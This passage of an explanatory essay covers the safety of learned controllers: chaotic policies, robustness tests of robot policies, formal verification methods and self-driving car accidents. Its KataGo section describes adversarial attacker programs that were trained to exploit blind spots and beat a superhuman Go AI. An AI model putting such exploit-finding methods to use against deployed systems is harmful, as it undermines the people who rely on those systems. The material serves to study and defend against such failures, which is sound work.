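This is a worst case. If the reward is the same everywhere, for instance, the total is smooth no matter how chaotic the motion is. Wang and colleagues therefore tested three standard simulated tasks, using networks with random settings. For a pendulum, which isn't chaotic, the total reward was smooth. For an acrobot, a chaotic double pendulum, they estimated α at 0.43 with a discount factor of 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.99, the curve was jagged even over changes of about one ten-millionth. A hopping robot's curve was almost straight with a discount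 factor of 0.8 and jagged with 0.99.

A designer can smooth the curve by lowering the discount factor, but later consequences will then have little effect on the policy. With a discount factor of 0.9, a crash 50 steps ahead has about half a per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

A fractal reward helps explain why a small update can ruin a good policy, but training often succeeds anyway. Young and Pugeault's policies scored well with a discount factor of 0.99 and exponents far above 0.01. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, cite earlier work that offers a likely explanation. Many policies choose their actions partly at random during training, which averages the reward over nearby actions and smooths out its finest jaggedness. In some tasks, this averaging also blurs the goal so much that training fails.

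### Unpredictable motion with a predictable result

Young and Pugeault's own measurements give a reason to doubt their argument that nobody can guarantee safe and reliable behaviour from a chaotic controller. When Dreamer V3 balanced a pole on a cart, the motion was mildly chaotic and never settled, but it stayed within a region where the reward was high. They also calculated a separate exponent for the reward, which was negative in this task, meaning that runs that began almost alike earned similar rewards even though they came to move differently. An observer could therefore predict the result but not the individual movements, as with Deep Blue's chess.

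Averages can also be predictable when individual paths are not. Rudd-Jones and colleagues illustrate this with a sequence in which each number is a constant times s(1 − s), where s is the previous number. For some constants, two such sequences that start almost identically soon diverge, but in the long run both spend the same proportion of time near any given value. Similarly, the operator of a chaotic delivery van might be unable to predict where in its lane it will be in a minute, but know that it spends 1% of its time within ten centimetres of the kerb. Such predictions require stable averages, which Rudd-Jones and colleagues assume in their proofs. They expect most practical systems to meet this condition because sensor noise and other randomness have a smoothing effect.

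The danger therefore depends on which states are in the region where the motion stays. For the walking robots, that region included falls and other low-reward states, so chaos affected the result. Even when the reward is predictable, behaviour it doesn't measure may not be. A humanoid whose arms swing chaotically might earn the same score on every run, but anyone standing next to it needs to know where the arms will go.

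A low exponent doesn't make a controller good, either. In *GIFT*, a humanoid trained to walk with PPO had an exponent of 0.012 and scored 28 out of 1,000, while one trained with SAC had an exponent of 0.19 and scored 920. The pavement van's driving might have a negative exponent. To call a chaotic controller safe, an engineer would have to show that it never leaves a safe region. Exponents estimated from sample runs can't show that, but proofs that use Lyapunov functions, which are different from Lyapunov exponents, sometimes can.

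### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

A policy can also behave steadily in every situation its designers have examined and fail badly in one they haven't. KataGo, a free program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacking program played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could submit any position to KataGo's neural network and see the output, but it couldn't inspect or alter the network.

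The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker had more points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. A hand-written rule about passing stopped it completely, so the researchers trained a new attacker against the patched program. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. It won 97% of games against an unpatched KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, which is well above human level. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions, which can take over an hour per move, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

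The attacker plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo because KataGo evaluates the ring incorrectly. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture, so an operator who relied on that estimate would have had almost no warning. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

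KataGo had the right goal and made a systematic error. Nobody could have predicted the error before someone found the ring, but after that people could reproduce it at will. The program had been public since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, none of its many users had exploited the flaw before then.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon won almost nothing. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each:

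- Against KataGo's version from the end of 2023, a new trick that makes it give away two stones for nothing won 91% of games at 512 positions per move. A larger kind of ring won 56% against the version of May 2024, even at 65,536 positions per move.
- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to train. The final version lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing as the defender, won 81% at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Another attacker still won 42% at 65,536.
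- They also built a strong Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the usual type was at fault. A retrained ring attack won 78% of games against it.

Tseng and colleagues found that it is easy to defend against any one fixed attack, and that their defences made new attacks harder to develop. But no defence withstood an opponent that could train against the finished program. Most controllers never face such an opponent, so these win rates don't measure how often a similar flaw would cause an accident. They show that a program can play far better than humans on average and still have flaws that a human beginner could learn to avoid.

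### Robot policies under small changes

Robots can run into unfamiliar conditions even without an opponent. Many of the newest robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Developers build them from AI models that already handle pictures and text. Researchers often test these policies on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a coffee pot on a stove.

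*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such policies on tasks altered by seven kinds of modest change, one at a time. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each of four of these policies completed under some of the changes.

| Policy | No change | Camera moved | Arm starts in a different pose | Instruction reworded | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 25.3 |
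| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 80.0 |

Further tests suggested that OpenVLA-OFT did well with new wording because it was mostly ignoring the instruction. On one group of tasks, it did about as well with no instruction at all. When the researchers asked for a different object, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original task. Success also fell sharply when the researchers moved the target object, which suggests that the policies had memorized movements to a place and were not competently pursuing a wrong target such as the soup.

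*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) likewise attributes scores above 90% largely to memorization. Some of its most striking results need careful interpretation, however, because the official leaderboard gives a policy the original instruction but scores it on the altered task, which makes scores near zero inevitable (*RoboDuo*, 2026). With the correct instruction, π0.5, the successor to π0, averaged 32% across altered tasks and positions.

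Policies have improved a great deal since then. In the 2025 tests, no policy completed more than about 50% of tasks when the arm started in a different pose. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its own policy completed 96% under that change, 87.8% across all seven kinds of change, and 98.2% with no change. π0.5 came second across the seven kinds, with 85.7%. Changes in camera angle remain difficult. Six models tested in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) averaged 58% when the camera changed. The model least affected by changes ranked below several others on the unaltered tasks, so a high score under standard conditions is a weak guide to performance under different ones.

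In another approach, a language model writes code that controls the robot. *CaPtain* (2026) reports that one such agent kept 90% of its normal success rate under the LIBERO-Plus changes, compared with between 20% and 87% for most published policies. But the agent's result comes from a sample of 700 cases, while the other policies' results come from all 10,030.

These tests mostly set up the altered scene before the robot begins. In *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), where the scene changes partway through a task, success rates dropped by a further 13 to 21 percentage points. *Ego Guidance* (2026) tested π0.5 on physical hardware, with ten trials each of handling a cucumber and a flower. The success rate fell from 90% to 35% when a similar object lay nearby, such as a carrot beside the cucumber.

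Single words can matter just as much. In *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026), π0.5 turned on a simulated stove in every trial when told to "switch on the stove", but in only 2% of trials when told to "switch on the hot plate". Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised π0's success on one task by 44 points. π0.5 was much steadier in other tests. Rewording direct instructions left its success rate at 86.7% on the physical robots of *Spa-Bench* (2026), and rewording an object's name changed it by no more than five points in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026). These results are compatible because Watts and Cui searched for the wordings that made the biggest difference, while the other tests averaged over a few ordinary ones. A policy can therefore be robust to most phrases and still fail almost every time on one that a customer might use.

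Because these failures repeat, people can learn to avoid them. Watts and Cui had a language model study how π0 performed with thousands of phrasings and write 10 to 20 rules, such as never changing "plate" to "dish". A second model then used the rules to reword each new instruction before the robot started. On 12 tasks not used to write the rules, π0's success rate rose by between 16% and 27% relative to its previous level, without retraining.

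Other failures follow no such pattern. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) compares 80 pairs of simulated household runs that differ in a single condition. Severe blurring of the camera image predictably turned all 59 successes into failures, but a slight change in lighting turned 7 successes into failures and 6 failures into successes. The total number of successes fell only from 59 to 58, even though about one run in six had a different outcome. Some of those reversals may come from random choices within the policy rather than from the lighting. Telling the two apart would require repeating each run under identical conditions.

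## What can be proved about a learned controller before it is deployed?

Tests only sample a controller's behaviour, and a flaw like KataGo's can go unnoticed for years. A proof can cover every state in a range, including states nobody has tried. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, simulated a small problem in which a rover steers round obstacles with an imperfect estimate of its own position. They ran 10,000 trials with random errors from each starting state. These trials missed many starting states from which some sequence of errors leads to a crash, but a calculation that covered all the possible errors found them.

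Such calculations are possible because a trained network is a fixed piece of arithmetic, which engineers can analyse like any other formula.

### Bounding a network's outputs

A neural network consists of neurons. In the commonest kind, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. Suppose the delivery van steers with a network of two neurons. The input x is the van's distance to the left of the lane's centre, from −1 to 1 metre, and the output is the number of degrees to steer right:

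steering = ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(2x − 1) − 1

The firm wants a proof that the van never steers more than 1.1 degrees to the right.

The crudest method tracks the range of possible values through the network. As x goes from −1 to 1, 2x + 1 goes from −1 to 3, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 3, and the second's lies between 0 and 1. This gives an upper bound of 3 − 0 − 1 = 2 degrees on the steering angle. The bound is too loose to prove anything useful because the first neuron outputs 3 only when x is 1, when the second outputs 1, not 0.

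A better method keeps track of x by enclosing each neuron between straight lines. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a leading verification program does this. If a neuron's weighted sum z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The first neuron's output is therefore at most 1.5x + 1.5. With α = 0.75, the second neuron's output is at least 1.5x − 0.75. When we subtract, x cancels out and the steering angle is at most 2.25 − 1 = 1.25 degrees.

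That is still above 1.1, so the last step is to split the range. If x is negative, the second neuron's output is zero and the first's is at most 1, so the van doesn't steer right. If x is zero or more, the first neuron's output is 2x + 1 and the second's is at least 2x − 1, so the angle is at most (2x + 1) − (2x − 1) − 1 = 1 degree. The angle is below 1.1 degrees in both cases, which proves the firm's claim.

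Alpha-beta-CROWN automates these steps. It keeps splitting the ranges it can't settle, and can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. It also searches for inputs that break the rule, and reports "unknown" if it runs out of time.

### ACAS Xu

The classic test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its original design looked up advice in a table of about two gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and takes five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft.

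Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved several properties of the ACAS Xu neural networks, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. For example, they proved that the networks they checked never advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They also found an input for which one network broke a rule they had hoped to prove. The networks are still a standard test for verification tools. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* shows engineers how to check them against the requirements used in VNN-COMP, a competition for network verifiers.

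Each of these proofs covers a single piece of advice, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of decisions and on how the aircraft respond to them.

### Following the closed loop

Reachability analysis covers a series of decisions. It starts with a set of possible states, such as every position within a metre of the lane's centre, and repeats four steps:

- Bound the controller's outputs over the whole set.
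- Use the plant's equations to bound every state that could occur before the next decision.
- Enclose the states that could follow in a new set with a simple shape, such as a box.
- Check whether any of these states is unsafe.

If the analysis finds no unsafe state in 50 rounds, the controller is safe for 50 decisions. If a new set of states lies entirely inside the previous one, the system can't reach any new states, and the proof holds forever. Because the sets include states the system can't actually reach, a failed proof doesn't show that the controller is unsafe.

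*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed-loop test with VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that tells pilots to climb or descend. VerticalCAS uses nine networks, each with five layers of 20 neurons. The test starts 25 seconds before two aircraft are due to meet, with one about 130 feet above the other and descending. They must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for the next ten seconds.

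The verification covered two kinds of pilot, one who always chooses the middle acceleration that the advice allows and one who always chooses the worst. At a descent rate of 19.5 feet per second, the tools proved that the aircraft stayed far enough apart with either pilot. At 22.5 feet per second, they proved this only for the first pilot and found a violation with the second. At 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second, the aircraft came too close with either pilot.

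No advice from the networks could have prevented the failures at the two fastest rates, because the model limits the pilot's upward acceleration to a third of gravity. An aircraft 129 feet above the other and descending at 25.5 feet per second will be only about 99.5 feet above it two seconds later, even if the pilot pulls up as hard as the model allows from the start.

### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

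A certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state of the system and has properties that permanently rule out certain behaviour. With a certificate, there is no need to follow the system step by step.

A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at a target state. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it shrinks by at least a fixed share κ at every step:

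V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) × V(current state)

Suppose each correction removes a fifth of the van's distance from the centre of the lane, so x becomes 0.8x. Then V = x² works, because each correction reduces it to 0.64x². After ten corrections, V is about 1% of its original value. An engineer has to check only one step from every state in a region, and make sure that no step leaves the region. If these checks pass, the result holds for any number of steps.

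A barrier function B proves that a system never enters an unsafe state. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) uses a definition in which B is zero or more at every starting state and negative at every unsafe one. B may fall while it is large but must stop falling by the time it reaches zero, so no path can lead from a starting state to an unsafe one. If the kerbs are a metre either side of the centre and the van always moves back towards the centre, B = 1 − x² is a barrier function, where x is the van's distance from the centre in metres.

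Unlike a Lyapunov function, a barrier function doesn't require the motion to settle. It could therefore certify a chaotic controller, such as the pole-balancing one that Young and Pugeault studied, as long as the motion stays in a safe region.

For complicated plants, engineers often train a second neural network to serve as the certificate, and then have to prove that it meets the conditions. Alpha-beta-CROWN can treat the controller, plant and certificate as one large formula and bound the change in V over a whole region. Li and colleagues also describe using these bounds during training. In a simulated drone task, this produced a controller that was five times faster to verify than one trained only on examples of failure.

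Verifying a controller before deployment is difficult because the number of states to check grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with 100 points along each variable has 10,000 points for two variables and 10²⁴ for twelve. Henzinger and colleagues propose checking only the region just ahead of the system while it runs, which takes much less computation but provides no guarantee before deployment.

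### What the tools could verify in 2026

The developers of closed-loop verification tools compare them each year on shared problems. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) ran five tools on 12 problems. In 2026 the developers ran four of the tools on the same problems again and got almost identical results, although one tool had become considerably faster.

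Some problems include several controllers or starting conditions, so there are 23 cases in all. Between them, the 2026 tools proved that the controller met its specification in 14 cases and found violations in seven. In the other two, a tool succeeded only after its developers narrowed the range of starting states. The table shows six of the problems.

| Task | State variables | Time horizon | Decisions | Result |
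|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another that brakes | 6 | 5 s | 50 | All four tools proved it safe |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 6 s | 30 | Two tools proved both controllers safe |
| Drone climbing to a set height | 12 | 5 s | 50 | Two tools proved success; a third could not |
| Aeroplane staying within limits | 12 | 2 s | 20 | Three tools found a violation |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | Proved only for a narrower range of starts |
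| Pole balancing on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 500 | Proved only for a narrower range of starts |

None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. The drone's network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and verifying it took between 33 seconds and nearly an hour, depending on the tool. Verification time also depends heavily on how the controller was trained. One tool took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller for the robot and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained to cope with uncertainty about the robot's position and speed.

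Retraining a controller that fails verification may fix one fault and introduce another. The faulty decision may also come well before the crash, as when a car is already going too fast to brake in time. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, November 2026) presents a repair method that deals with both problems. It applies to controllers that divide the possible states into cells and take one fixed action in each. When reachability analysis finds an unsafe state, the method looks for a safer action at that step. If there isn't one, it goes back a step and tries again. A solver then looks for a set of changes that is consistent across all the failures, and the controller's actions in every other cell stay the same.

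On a car-following task with two state variables, the method repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. It took about 19 seconds per controller and changed about 13% of the cells. On another driving task, a controller failed verification even though 1,000 test runs had revealed nothing unsafe, and it passed after 39 cells were changed. The original failure may have come from a rare but real fault or just from loose bounds. Kresse and colleagues also certified three controllers for spacecraft docking, but these were of their own type, which is easier to verify than the competition's network. They name scaling to more variables as the most important remaining challenge.

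### A drug controller with no time limit

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) proves a safety property for a neural network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. The network chooses a dose every 12 hours based on five inputs: the drug concentration, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 neurons.

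The proof has two parts. A network verifier called Marabou checks one condition for all permitted inputs:

current concentration + peak rise from the new dose ≤ safe limit

For example, if the safe limit is 20 units and each gram adds 10 units at its peak, a patient at 15 units may receive at most half a gram.

The other part uses Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to extend this result to any number of doses. The interval between doses has to be long enough for each dose to reach its peak before the next. The drug left over from earlier doses is then already declining when a new dose arrives, so the total concentration can't exceed the concentration at that moment plus the new dose's peak. The same argument applies to every later dose.

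This method neatly avoids the errors that build up over time in reachability analysis. It works because a simple condition on one dose guarantees safety for ever, but many systems have no such condition. The proof also relies on Marabou being free of bugs, since Rocq accepts its result without checking it.

### Four gaps between a proof and a safe controller

A proof about a closed loop applies to the equations that model the plant, and these may be wrong. One tool in the 2026 competition models controllers as reacting continuously, while the others model them as acting at fixed intervals. This difference reversed the result for a pendulum controller that acts 20 times a second. Three tools proved that the controller met its specification, but the one that models continuous reactions found a violation.

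The vancomycin proof has a more serious problem of this kind. Its equations describe a drug that patients swallow, but doctors give vancomycin for severe infections by drip, because the gut absorbs very little of it. The proof also treats the body as a single well-mixed volume and assumes that each patient clears the drug at a constant rate, but that rate depends on the kidneys, which the drug can damage.

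Cameras also make it harder to prove a controller safe. An engineer can easily specify a range of positions or speeds, but nobody knows how to define mathematically the set of all images that a runway camera might produce. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem for a simulated aircraft that has to stay within 10 metres of the runway's centre line as it taxis. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula does the steering. They measured the network's errors on test images and proved that the aircraft would stay safe for 20 seconds if future errors stayed within bounds that covered 99.68% of those observed.

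This proof doesn't cover the remaining 0.32%, or errors in conditions that the test images don't represent, such as unfamiliar weather. If errors were independent, a 20-second run at ten images a second would have a nearly even chance of including at least one error outside the bounds. In practice, a patch of glare would affect many images in a row. One bad estimate might not send the aircraft off the runway, but a series of them might.

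Bounds also loosen over long horizons. If a square region of states turns by 45 degrees, an upright box that encloses it has twice the area. The next step starts from the larger box, so the area can double again. Lin and colleagues compared a tool of this kind with their own method, which calculates on a fine grid. For a rover approaching an obstacle, the tool's estimate of the dangerous region was 1.9 times as large as theirs after half a second and 3.2 times as large after 2.5 seconds. The grid method avoids this growth but is practical only for a few variables. Chaotic motion, like that of the simulated walking robots, enlarges the bounds further because the true set of reachable states also spreads out.

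Finally, the specification may omit something that matters. Better mathematics can tighten loose bounds, but it can't identify a missing requirement. The vancomycin proof, for example, rules out only overdoses. A controller that gave every patient a negligible dose would meet the specification but leave their infections untreated. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, because they built it to demonstrate the method.

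### What a certificate does about each danger

A valid certificate limits harm whatever its cause. Suppose the delivery firm proves, with an accurate model of the van and its sensors, that the van never leaves the road. This rules out both swerving into a hedge and taking a short cut along the pavement, whether the cause would have been sensitivity to shadows, an untested situation or skilful pursuit of punctuality.

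A proof covers only the harms that its specification names. A delivery van proved never to leave the road could still swerve into oncoming traffic. If a firm proved only that every parcel arrives within the hour, a van that met the deadline by driving on the pavement would pass, and a safer but slower van would fail. Such omissions are likely to matter more when the controller is competent, because it will cause an omitted harm whenever that serves its goal, whereas an erratic controller will do so only by accident.

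A controller that responds steadily to small changes is easier to verify than an erratic one, because its reachable sets stay small.

### Why language-model agents have no comparable certificate

Size is one obstacle to proving anything about the office agent that a firm asked to reduce the cost of storing data. Language models have billions of parameters, while the competition's networks have at most a thousand neurons. This obstacle may shrink, since alpha-beta-CROWN can already represent transformers, the type of network behind language models, and Sirman and colleagues report that Marabou can handle networks with up to 68 million nodes.

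Even a much faster verifier would need a model of the plant, a bounded set of inputs and a specification. The agent's plant includes the firm's software, outside websites and the people who answer its emails, and nobody has equations for how all of these respond. Its inputs are texts of almost any kind, so there is no obvious equivalent of "x between −1 and 1". The agent may take thousands of steps, many involving random choices, and errors in the bounds would build up at each one. The specification is just as hard to write. An employee would understand "Don't delete anything the firm needs", but a program couldn't check it as a condition on the network's outputs.

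Engineers can prove narrower claims about the ordinary software around the agent, for instance that its account has no permission to delete backups. Such a proof doesn't require understanding the language model, but it doesn't rule out harm that the agent could do with the permissions it has.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending mathematical guarantees to far more capable systems. Its framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. The vancomycin controller has all three parts on a small scale.

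Proofs are attractive mainly because they are much easier to check than to find. A powerful AI system could design a controller for a power grid and supply a proof that the controller is safe. People wouldn't have to trust the AI system, because a small, well-understood program could check the proof. A correct proof would be equally good whether the AI that wrote it was reliable, erratic or trying to deceive them.

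Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs concern symbols and not the physical world. He thinks we can hope at best for guarantees about rough approximations of how AI systems behave in the world, over short periods. The vancomycin and taxiing examples support his objection, because both proofs depend on simplifications that may not hold in reality. The vancomycin proof is a partial exception to his claim about short periods, since it has no time limit, but it achieves this by using a very simple model of the body.

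Supporters of the proposal accept that a guarantee is only as reliable as its world model. They answer that the model can allow for uncertainty by including a wide range of possibilities, and that a monitor can hand over to a backup controller if observations contradict the model. The remaining disagreement is about whether a model can be broad enough to include what actually happens, yet narrow enough to let the system do anything useful. The margin between the two can be small. When Lin and colleagues widened the error bounds for their aircraft from 99.68% to 99.7% of observed errors, the original controller was no longer provably safe. Other settings of the same steering formula were still provably safe, so redesigning the controller could recover some of the lost guarantee.

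Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the idea with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Alessandro Abate, who co-wrote the proposal, also worked on the November 2026 repair method, which automatically produces certified controllers for small problems. But the competition's results barely changed between 2025 and 2026, and its largest problems have twelve state variables. Guaranteed safety is therefore a realistic aim for some well-understood machines, but nobody has yet written the world model and specification it would require for agents that work among people and on the open internet.

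## What have accidents with self-driving cars shown?

Driverless taxis carry passengers through several American cities, although nobody has proved their software safe the way engineers have for small networks. The software combines learned networks with rules that people wrote. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven more than 100 million miles with it by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States. No other learned controllers have such a long public record of operating around strangers.

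Investigators can often reconstruct an accident to within a fraction of a second from the car's own data, and companies have to describe safety defects in recall reports. In several of the best-documented cases, the car carried out a sensible routine in the wrong circumstances, either because its software had misjudged the scene or because a rule didn't cover the situation. The car neither swerved at random nor pursued a goal its designers had never wanted.

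### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

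The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. To predict where an object would go, the software combined its past positions with a typical goal for its type. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. But whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the past positions. It gave no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary.

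| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
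| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. A few seconds of her past positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, but the software kept discarding them.

When the software finally predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it didn't brake. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. The operator heard no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision altogether. By then hard braking couldn't prevent it, so the car began to slow gently and sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking system that Volvo had built into the car.

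A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that the lost positions mattered. If the software had predicted her path correctly 2.6 seconds before the impact, the car could have stopped before reaching her by braking at about 5 metres per second squared, which was within the software's limit of 7.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian, who had crossed outside a crosswalk and had drugs in her blood.

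The software's labels for the woman were erratic, changing repeatedly as she walked across the road. The rest of the failure was systematic. On any run, the software would have discarded an object's past positions when its label changed, paused before emergency braking and failed to expect a pedestrian to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber later changed the software to keep those past positions. The labels could still change repeatedly, but with much less effect on where the car expected the object to go.

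Uber had introduced the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. Other companies have had that problem. Cruise, a taxi company that General Motors owned, filed a recall over sudden braking in August 2024, after an investigation analysed data from 7,632 hard-braking events, Smart Cities Dive reports. A car that brakes hard without a visible reason is the nearest real counterpart to the swerving van, at least for the driver behind. If the software's perception stays the same, making it less ready to brake will reduce false alarms but cause more collisions like the one in Tempe.

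### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise taxi with nobody inside hit a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her along the street. Cruise commissioned an inquiry, for which the consultancy Exponent analysed the taxi's data. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from the inquiry's reports. Times are measured from the taxi's impact with the woman.

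- At 7.9 seconds before, she stepped onto a crosswalk ahead of the taxi and a human-driven Nissan in the next lane. Both cars had a green light. While she crossed the taxi's lane, the taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time.
- At 4.7 seconds before, she stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The paths that the taxi's software predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider that they might collide.
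- At 2.9 seconds before, the Nissan hit her. The taxi's software lost track of her about a second later and afterwards recognized her only intermittently.
- At 0.78 seconds before, she entered the taxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it. The taxi could have avoided her by braking at once, but its software sent the command half a second later. It hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her with its left front wheel.
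- At 1.78 seconds after, the taxi stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again with the woman underneath, and dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

She was badly hurt but survived. The taxi moved off because its software had recorded a side impact, and Cruise had programmed it to pull over out of the traffic after that kind of collision. Its other main response, for different kinds of collision, was to stay where it was. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb, but the software had the wrong location for it. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software detected them briefly but never identified them.

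Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The pull-over routine worked as designed, but Cruise had designed it for a different kind of accident. When the woman's body held the car back, one front wheel spun at perhaps 20 mph. A separate check for wheel slip then stopped the car. Without that check, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

This was competent action on a false belief, meaning that the software's record of the situation was wrong and everything it did next followed from that record. The error was also systematic. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says the fault could affect other collisions with a pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car. Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. It recalled the software in all 950 of its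 driverless units and said the taxi would have stayed still with the update. Cruise had gone out of business by the time NHTSA closed the federal investigation and, in its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), accepted the recall as addressing the defect.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about the moments before the impact. Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident. Koopman answers that its software had tracked a pedestrian stranded in traffic until another car hit her, and that any of this could have served as a warning. By Exponent's own figures, prompt braking would have prevented the contact, which partly supports him. Few human drivers could have reacted in 0.78 seconds, though a cautious one might have slowed when she became stranded. Whether the taxi drove badly before the impact therefore depends on whether one compares it with a typical human driver or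 with the fast-reacting machine that the industry advertises. They have no such dispute about what followed, since Exponent accepts that an attentive human would have realized that something had happened and stopped to look.

Cruise's taxis had repeatedly stopped in the road and blocked traffic, and the company had faced intense public criticism for it. Koopman also thinks it plausible that this criticism may have been why Cruise wanted its cars to move so soon after a crash.

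### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has swung out its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In Atlanta in autumn 2025, a Waymo taxi stopped for such a bus, then drove round the front of it, close to children who were getting off, and down its other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation that October.

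Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to two parts of the software that worked badly together. Waymo had long programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 it released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. The rule had never caused this before. An engineer checking the rule and the predictor separately might have found nothing wrong with either.

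As in San Francisco, the car acted competently on a false premise, in this case that it had to move out of the bus's way. The bus was standing still to let children on or off. The software also wrongly ranked clearing the road above staying stopped for a stop arm, and Waymo's fix reversed that ranking.

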